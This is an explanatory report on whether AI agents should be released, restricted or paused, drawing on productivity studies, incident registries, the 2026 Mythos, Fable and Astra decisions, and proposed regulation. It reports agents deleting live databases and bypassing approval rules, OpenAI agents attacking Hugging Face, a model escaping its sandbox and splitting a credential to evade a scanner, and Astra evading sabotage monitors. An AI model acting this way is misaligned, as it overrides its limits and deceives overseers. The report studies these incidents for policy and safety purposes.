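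The evidence for workers is mixed. Taobao's workers could take on more chats in the same time and earn more, if enough customers were waiting. Elsewhere, some people have lost their jobs. Lichtenberg reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and that they see weaker employment in customer service, marketing and graphic design. That count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling, but it also depends on companies giving the true reason for their cuts. In the Census working paper, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. People who lose work to an agent don't necessarily benefit from it, so delaying deployment would help some of them.

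Taobao workers without the agent took about 15 seconds longer per chat. On Taobao's busiest days, with a million chats, going without the agent would add about 4,100 hours of chat time. Workers handle roughly three chats at once, so the extra working time would be nearer 1,300 hours, or two minutes for each of the platform's 38,000 workers. Customers with standard problems would wait longer for an answer but, judging by their ratings, be happier with the service.

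In METR's pilot, a participant who had only the older model lost about 3.6 hours of an eight-hour day. A research team that spends most of its time on such problems would lose a lot of time by postponing the newer model. In METR's second trial, AI saved programmers between 4% and 18% of the time the work takes by hand, and it probably saves more on the tasks that developers refused to submit.

Most firms would have lost little by waiting until now to adopt AI, if the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues are right about the past three years. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a gain that firms could miss by waiting longer. But this is a forecast, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about AI's effect even after finishing the work.

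## Whether narrow tools would be a safer substitute

A firm that distrusts agents can still use AI as a narrow tool, for example to suggest a reply or a line of code. If narrow tools gave people most of the benefit and did much less harm, there would be little reason to put up with unreliable agents.

In software, narrow tools have given part of the benefit that agents give. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI, and matched each one with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40% and the number of software releases by 10%. With agents added, the total gains were 180% in commits and 30% in releases.

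Autocomplete, the narrow tool, raised releases by 10%, about a third of the total gain. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by another 20%. Together these gains compound to 32%, which is roughly the whole increase, so agents working unattended seem to have added many commits but few or no releases. The programmers chose when to adopt each tool, and some may have done so because they had a big project coming up, so the true gains could be smaller.

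### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk to people increases as users hand over more control. It ranks systems on five levels by how much the model decides. The last column of the table applies each level to an inbox.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarizes a message |
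| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Marks a message as urgent, and the program then sends an alert |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and on what | Picks a message and files it in a folder |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Works through the inbox until it is clear |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to clear the inbox |

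Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from companies, researchers and the press, listed 14 values, such as privacy and efficiency, and reasoned about how each would fare as autonomy increased. They did not count harms. Efficiency could rise or fall, since an agent saves time until somebody has to fix its errors. They argue that safety, security and privacy get worse, partly because steps that are harmless separately can do damage together. Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write code that nobody foresaw.

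"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds no clear benefit in full autonomy and favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. It therefore doesn't argue for using only narrow tools. Its four authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked 17 months after the paper came out. The attack was close to what they had warned about.

The paper's top level is broader than its name suggests. The text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but the scale requires only that it write and run code, which ordinary coding agents do routinely. The scale also ranks systems by what the model decides, without accounting for what those decisions can affect. The PocketOS deletion took one request with an overly broad key, and a third-level system with that key could have sent it. A fifth-level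 agent in a sealed test environment could have destroyed nothing outside that environment.

### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to build advanced AI that isn't an agent at all. The paper calls this design Scientist AI. It is mainly about the risk that future systems more capable than people will escape human control, but the design would also apply to smaller harms.

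A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Each theory gets a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ probability of the data if the theory is true × simplicity of the theory

A theory's simplicity falls exponentially with its length in bits. If each extra bit halves it, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and has to fit the data much better to reach the same weight. The system keeps considering every plausible theory instead of settling on the most likely one.

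The Replit deletion illustrates why that matters. Suppose the evidence made it 90% likely that the tests ran on a separate database and 10% likely that they ran on the live one. An agent that settled on the more likely theory would run the tests. A Scientist AI would estimate the chance of wiping live records at about 10%, and a program that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would stop the agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail in this way, as well as to help human scientists and to help researchers build more capable AI safely.

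"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" argues that an AI system needs goals, intelligence and affordances (the range of actions open to it) before people can lose control of it in the ways the paper warns about. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, and its only action is to output probabilities. The proposal restricts both goals and affordances because these properties come in degrees, and one restriction might fail.

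The proposal's weak point is that users could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, have another program carry out the answer, and feed the result back in. They propose having another copy of the Scientist AI refuse dangerous questions, and they add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. A guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so an inexpensive one couldn't check the strongest agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that useful AI doesn't have to be an agent, but their proposal is a research plan and provides no evidence that today's narrow tools can replace today's agents.

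### Whether harm rises with autonomy

The Agent Incident Registry seems to support Mitchell and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues labeled each record by how much the system did on its own. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share with realized harm was 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

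The counts behind those percentages are evidence against attributing them to autonomy. Each cell shows the number of records with realized harm out of all records of that kind.

| | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and real attacks | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 40 of 52 | 30 of 33 |
| Reported flaws and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 0 of 23 | 0 of 117 | 2 of 26 |
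| All records | 7 of 83 | 2 of 25 | 40 of 169 | 32 of 59 |

In the first row, the shares with harm are 86%, 100%, 77% and 91%, so harm doesn't rise steadily with autonomy. Almost nothing in the second row did harm. The overall share of harm rises because accidents and real attacks make up 8% of the records for assistants and 56% of those for fully autonomous agents. A given kind of event is about equally likely to have hurt someone in either group. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in their full catalog the same mix of events, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. The figure for agents that need approval rests on very few real events.

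This correction doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless either. If researchers prefer to test assistants, the correction removes a bias. But if autonomy causes accidents, autonomous agents will have more accidents among their records, and giving every group the same mix of records removes the effect in question.

The raw counts weakly support the second possibility. Fully autonomous agents account for 32 harms and assistants for 7. If people reported harms from both equally often, autonomous agents would have a lower rate of harm per task only if they had done more than about four and a half times as many tasks as assistants, which seems unlikely for 2022 to 2026. But the count for assistants leaves out cases in which a person followed an assistant's bad advice.

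The labels also bias the comparison in favor of requiring approval. Kumar and colleagues assigned them by how independently an agent acted during the event, regardless of what its maker advertised. An agent like Summer Yue's, which was told to wait for permission but acted anyway, would presumably count as at least semi-autonomous. Some failures of approval would then add to the harm recorded for more autonomous agents.

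In one comparison within a single product, however, seriously harmful actions were less common in the more autonomous mode. Claude Code's manual mode asks the user to approve commands. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of manual sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto sessions.

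Those percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. If, for example, the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto sessions, the flagged harms would amount to 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 100,000 auto sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users who choose auto mode may also do different work, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

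Better evidence comes from a test in which 1,053 paid programmers each encountered one dangerous command. The programmers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. So giving up human approval need not mean giving up control, if a checker that catches more dangerous commands replaces the person. Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures how much control a person gives up to the system, but it doesn't account separately for such a checker.

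### Harm through advice

A narrow tool can do harm through the person who relies on it. The Registry has 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them (86%) involved realized harm. For records in which the agent itself acted, the share is 33%. The same selection affects this comparison. Nobody records a wrong answer that the user ignored, so most advice enters the Registry only after it has hurt someone, and the gap therefore doesn't show that advice is far more dangerous than action.

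The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, describes such a case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two full-price flights and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it. The airline's actual policy excluded claims made after the trip, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer explained.

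Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the company's website, and found that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. The human adjudicator also made two C$10 mistakes in adding up the fares, which left the damages C$20 too low.

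The case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. But the case does show that leaving the next step to a person doesn't always prevent harm. Moffatt controlled every purchase and still lost money, and the tribunal saw no reason for Moffatt to have doubted the chatbot's answer. A narrow tool protects people best when they can judge its answers, as the owner of an inbox can when she recognizes a message she wants to keep.

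Some harms occur without the system taking any action. Of the 695 failures that Wang and colleagues collected for their study of people and agents, 453 happened at low autonomy, with the user taking part at each step. In one, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references, which an outside academic found only after publication. In another, a 14-year-old died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot companion, and a lawsuit alleges that the chatbot contributed to the death. These counts can't show which kind of system is riskier, because the failures date back to 2016 and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent.

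The same collection also supports narrow tools on one point. In 60 of the failures, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those happened at high autonomy.

### Why tools turn into agents

Even if narrow tools are safer, people may not keep them narrow. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI as a tool. His tool would calculate which action best serves some purpose and explain the result to the user, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, but that separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent by replacing the explanation with a command.

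Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues that competition will push people to do exactly that, because waiting for a person is slow. If human checking takes half of the time needed for a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. More generally:

greatest possible speedup = 1 ÷ share of the time that people take

If people take a tenth of the total time, faster software can make the whole process run at no more than ten times its original speed. As the software gets faster, people account for more of the remaining time, so removing them saves a larger share of it.

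Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and reached a superhuman level only after playing against itself. An agent can also always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

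This second argument is weaker as an objection to narrow tools. AlphaGo's practice moves took place inside a game, and choosing what to practice on doesn't require access to anyone's email. Developers can let a system act freely in training and still release it with permission only to advise. Branwen also cites a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win out economically despite the advantages of agents.

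Events have mostly supported Branwen's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from agents that make purchases on their own, but by August 2026 Binance was letting agents trade on customers' accounts.

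That same month Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Many users had already stopped deciding on each step. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though those customers may already have been busier.

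### Limiting what an agent can reach

Branwen's argument about speed applies much more to approvals than to permissions. Having a person approve each action takes time, but a spending cap or a mailbox connection with no delete command adds almost no delay. So a company that gives in to the pressure to remove people from the loop can still restrict what the agent is able to do. Bengio and colleagues also accept that narrow agents might operate safely if they can act only within their specialty, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment.

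Limiting an agent to certain tasks is harder than it sounds. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, so users who thought they had approved one tool had let Claude Code do nearly anything their account could.

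Agents can also take on permissions meant for somebody else. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. Wang and colleagues recount that this access let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon had limited access according to the engineer's role rather than the task of fixing the bug.

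A narrow tool can still take very large actions. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a firm whose automated trading went wrong faster than its staff could understand the problem. A trading program that can only buy and sell can ruin its owner, so its permissions have to limit amounts as well as kinds of action.

### Kind or degree

For a system as a whole, the difference between a tool and an agent is a matter of degree. Changing one setting in Claude Code moves it along Mitchell and colleagues' scale, or at least changes who checks it. A Scientist AI becomes part of an agent when someone puts it in a loop. So buying a product that its maker calls an assistant doesn't determine how much risk a firm is taking.

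For a single action, though, the distinction between tool and agent is definite, because it depends only on whether the program can complete that action without a person. An inbox program that suggested deletions and archived newsletters by itself would be a tool for deleting and an agent for archiving. If it had no means of sending mail, no model error could make it send an embarrassing reply.

Such a list has to include operations that few users would think of as actions. In the EchoLeak case, Kumar and colleagues classify Microsoft 365 Copilot as an assistant, but it could retrieve an email and display its contents without asking the user, and the attack relied on those two operations.

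## Decisions to hold back, restrict or release

Users can limit what an agent can access, but they can only choose among the agents that developers offer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held something back for safety reasons, with very different effects on customers. If a developer pauses training or delays a release, its customers keep using the existing models. If it withdraws a product, they lose something they may depend on, but any harm from the product also stops.

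| What stopped | Trigger | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Hacking ability seen in tests | 9 weeks, from April 7 | New safeguards, in a version called Fable 5 |
| All use of Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | A US government order | 19 days, from June 12 | An extra safeguard, after which the government lifted the order |
| Some training at OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face and a new model's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Tighter isolation and monitoring |
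| Release of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Its hacking ability | Until September 3 | More testing and safeguards |
| Some training at Anthropic | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Apparently, new controls on test environments |

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. In the system card, Anthropic says it made this decision because of the large increase in the model's capabilities. The company was mainly worried about hacking, that is, finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

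Willison thought this a reasonable trade-off. He quotes Anthropic as wanting safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class more widely, and planning to try them first on a less risky model. The condition he quotes gives no figure, such as the share of attacks the safeguards had to stop, so only Anthropic could judge when it had been met.

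Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that block responses in areas such as hacking and biology and usually pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, attributed the timing to the company "feeling more confident" in its guardrails. Anthropic also had financial reasons to release Fable. It had filed confidentially to go public about a week earlier, and it charged twice as much for Fable as for Opus 4.8.

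Anthropic never lifted the restriction on the less guarded version. When it released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it again limited the matching Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.

These limits target deliberate misuse and do little about accidents like the one at PocketOS. Although the release restricted hacking, Penn suggested in the same interview that customers could leave Fable running on long projects, potentially overnight, which would give the agent more autonomy.

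### Whether the Mythos restriction was warranted

Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June. Its analysis, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write an exploit for a known flaw. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

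The UK government's AI Security Institute also found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model was a clear improvement on its predecessors, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

There is less evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown flaws. Across 21 organizations, serious recorded flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers saw no sign that it found more than their earlier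 AI tools had.

The rise in discovered flaws therefore doesn't justify keeping the model from the public, because Anthropic could have paid for a large search with an older model and released the new one. The case for restricting it depends instead on the model's skill at writing exploits. Epoch AI concludes that if such models had been widely available, organizations would probably have had to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

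On this evidence, the restriction was reasonable in April, when Anthropic's new safeguards were unfinished. The company was still doubling the number of people working on them in the month before Fable's launch. But the restriction could only help for a while. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, a leading model that kept to the trend would have written exploits as well as the restricted one by about November. It is also hard to measure what defenders gained from the nine weeks, because there is no record of attacks that never happened. Defenders outside Glasswing did not have access to the model during that time.

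### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available.

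The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says they obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. According to Anthropic, the model identified some software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

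If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable took almost no hacking ability away from attackers. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders have little evidence against it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

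On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. Customers got Fable back on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers more early access to its most advanced models.

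### OpenAI's pause and the Astra delay

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and it had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" hacking risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), so the company was partly following an existing rule. It may also have felt political pressure, because Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action just over a week earlier.

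The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models intended for release. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, and that some of this work had since resumed under tighter controls. The largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, while work on products continued. OpenAI didn't say when the slowdown had started or when it would end.

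OpenAI's new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run. In July, OpenAI needed about ten days to learn what its agents were doing at Hugging Face. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and OpenAI will keep paying for it long after the pause.

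Astra reached its first customers on September 3, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited set of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got the model first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were to follow within days.

After the extra testing, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it with limits on its use. At launch, Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

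OpenAI also began monitoring Astra for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools for a customer. Monitoring is more relevant than blocking exploits when the concern is agents that overstep, but it isn't fully reliable. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks when researchers told it to.

The delay kept customers on the older GPT-5.6 Sol a little longer, although Astra produced far fewer unintended outcomes in OpenAI's own workplace tests. If that result holds outside those tests, delaying a model because attackers might misuse it can leave ordinary users with a more accident-prone model for longer.

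Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI set that bar itself and judged whether the model had met it.

### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause around the start of September. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model kept treating the test as a simulation even after it had seen evidence of a live internet connection, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

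The institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* attributes most of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

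Customers probably hardly noticed the pause in training. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same week it disclosed the pause, and Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which overstepped in the British test. Fable has more safeguards, so the test doesn't prove that Anthropic should have withdrawn it. But a company can stop training over an incident while continuing to sell a closely related model.

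The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and for how long. Axios reports that in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" by all the leading developers. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if needed. Such a mechanism would address the problem that a company pausing alone may lose customers to a competitor.

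### Agents already in use

No developer appears to have withdrawn an agent from customers because of harm the agent did. Replit changed its product after the 2025 deletion and kept selling it. The Fable suspension is the clearest withdrawal of a model already in use, but it happened because a government feared what attackers might do with the model. Agents built on Fable also remained largely usable, since people who used Fable in Claude Code could switch to another Anthropic model.

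In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, compares current agents to a car with defective brakes and argues that they should be recalled and kept off the market until developers can fix them. Two weeks earlier, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he had complained that the US government had ordered no recall or investigation over the agent incidents. Car regulators have specific legal powers to order recalls and investigations, but the US government has no equally clear powers over AI agents.

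### Who could compel a halt in the United States

The June order against Fable used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of these controls against advanced AI models. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. The firm says developers now need to consider checking their users' nationality. A developer that could do this could obey a similar order and still serve Americans, so export controls are a poor way to stop an agent that deletes its American users' data.

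The federal review of new models is officially voluntary. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), an executive order of June 2 invited developers to give security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models but gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. Yet by July 1 the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls that limited preview "government-mandated". After what had happened to Fable, OpenAI may have felt it couldn't refuse.

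The White House finalized its rules for the review in August but still hadn't published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. So customers and competitors couldn't know what a model had to do to pass.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate accord with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies are to set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. These pledges are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

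Three proposals in Congress would give the government firmer powers, but none had become law by early December. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes a liability rule only for the SAFE AI Act.

| | Approval before release | Power to block a model | Liability for harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Not required, and no binding federal safety standards | Yes | No rule described |
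| MONITOR Act | Required | Yes | No rule described |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators test models against binding standards | Yes, with emergency orders to halt | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions |

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The first two would rely on independent organizations for testing, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

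The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill requiring audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its original Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened during an internal test. The SAFE AI Act goes further by having evaluators also test models before a company deploys them internally. But some tests have to happen before any approval. An emergency power to halt work would have helped only if someone had noticed the attack in time.

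The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could apply whether or not an agent was on sale. It might give Hugging Face or the owners of the German wiki a claim against OpenAI, and it would give developers a financial reason to contain agents during tests. It would be harder to apply to the PocketOS case, where a court would have to divide liability for the rental firms' loss among PocketOS and the suppliers of its model, agent and hosting. Still, liability is probably the most useful of the three provisions against ordinary accidents, since a regulator is unlikely to block a model because it occasionally deletes a database.

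Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness, as Hashim and colleagues point out. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1 in less than five months.

### Europe and Australia

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete a database, so the original dates would probably have made little difference to Replit or PocketOS. Article 93 is more relevant to a halt, because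 it lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act provides for fines if the developer refuses.

Information Age reported in November that the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI after the Medicare breach. OpenAI had not released the agent involved, so a law meant to prevent such breaches would have to apply to work inside a foreign company's laboratory.

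## Arguments for releasing agents now and for waiting

A developer or regulator that can delay an agent's release still has to decide whether the delay is worthwhile. While people wait, they lose the time the agent would have saved them, and a better agent next year won't recover that time. Releasing the current version doesn't stop the developer from improving it. So if an agent already does more good than harm, people can use it now and switch to the better version later, and a delay only deprives them of the benefits in the meantime.

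People usually disagree about whether the agent already does more good than harm. If it doesn't, releasing it early makes things worse until a better version arrives, and only what developers learn from the release could justify it. The measured gains are also uneven, so a delay that loses one research team hours a day may make no noticeable difference to another firm.

### Faults that appear only in use

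OpenAI argues that releasing AI systems helps make them safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of its principles, the company says it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because of concerns about malicious use. At the time, it expected AI to become world-changing in one sudden jump, and it practiced for that by treating existing systems with great caution. It now expects steady progress and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this iterative deployment, and adds that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

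Laboratory tests miss some problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a newer example. The company let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, a workplace messaging program, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and posted the results on GitHub. In another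 run, a scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

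This is good evidence that real use reveals faults, but it supports a restricted release, because a limited group of employees found these problems under monitoring and no customer had to encounter them first. Even so, OpenAI could not fully undo the GitHub post. It closed the post quickly, but other participants had already copied the method into their own entries.

A small trial is likely to miss rare faults. If an agent does serious damage once in 100,000 tasks, a staff trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Ten million tasks by customers would reveal it, but would also produce about 100 cases of serious damage, harming many customers. A developer that widens access in stages and stops at the first serious case can learn most of the same things while harming fewer people.

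Lessons also don't automatically reach the people who need them. Replit separated its test and live databases in July 2025, but nine months later a different agent at another company found a key that could delete live data. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20, the same day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its closer monitoring of one model used by staff had not helped it notice what other agents were doing in a test.

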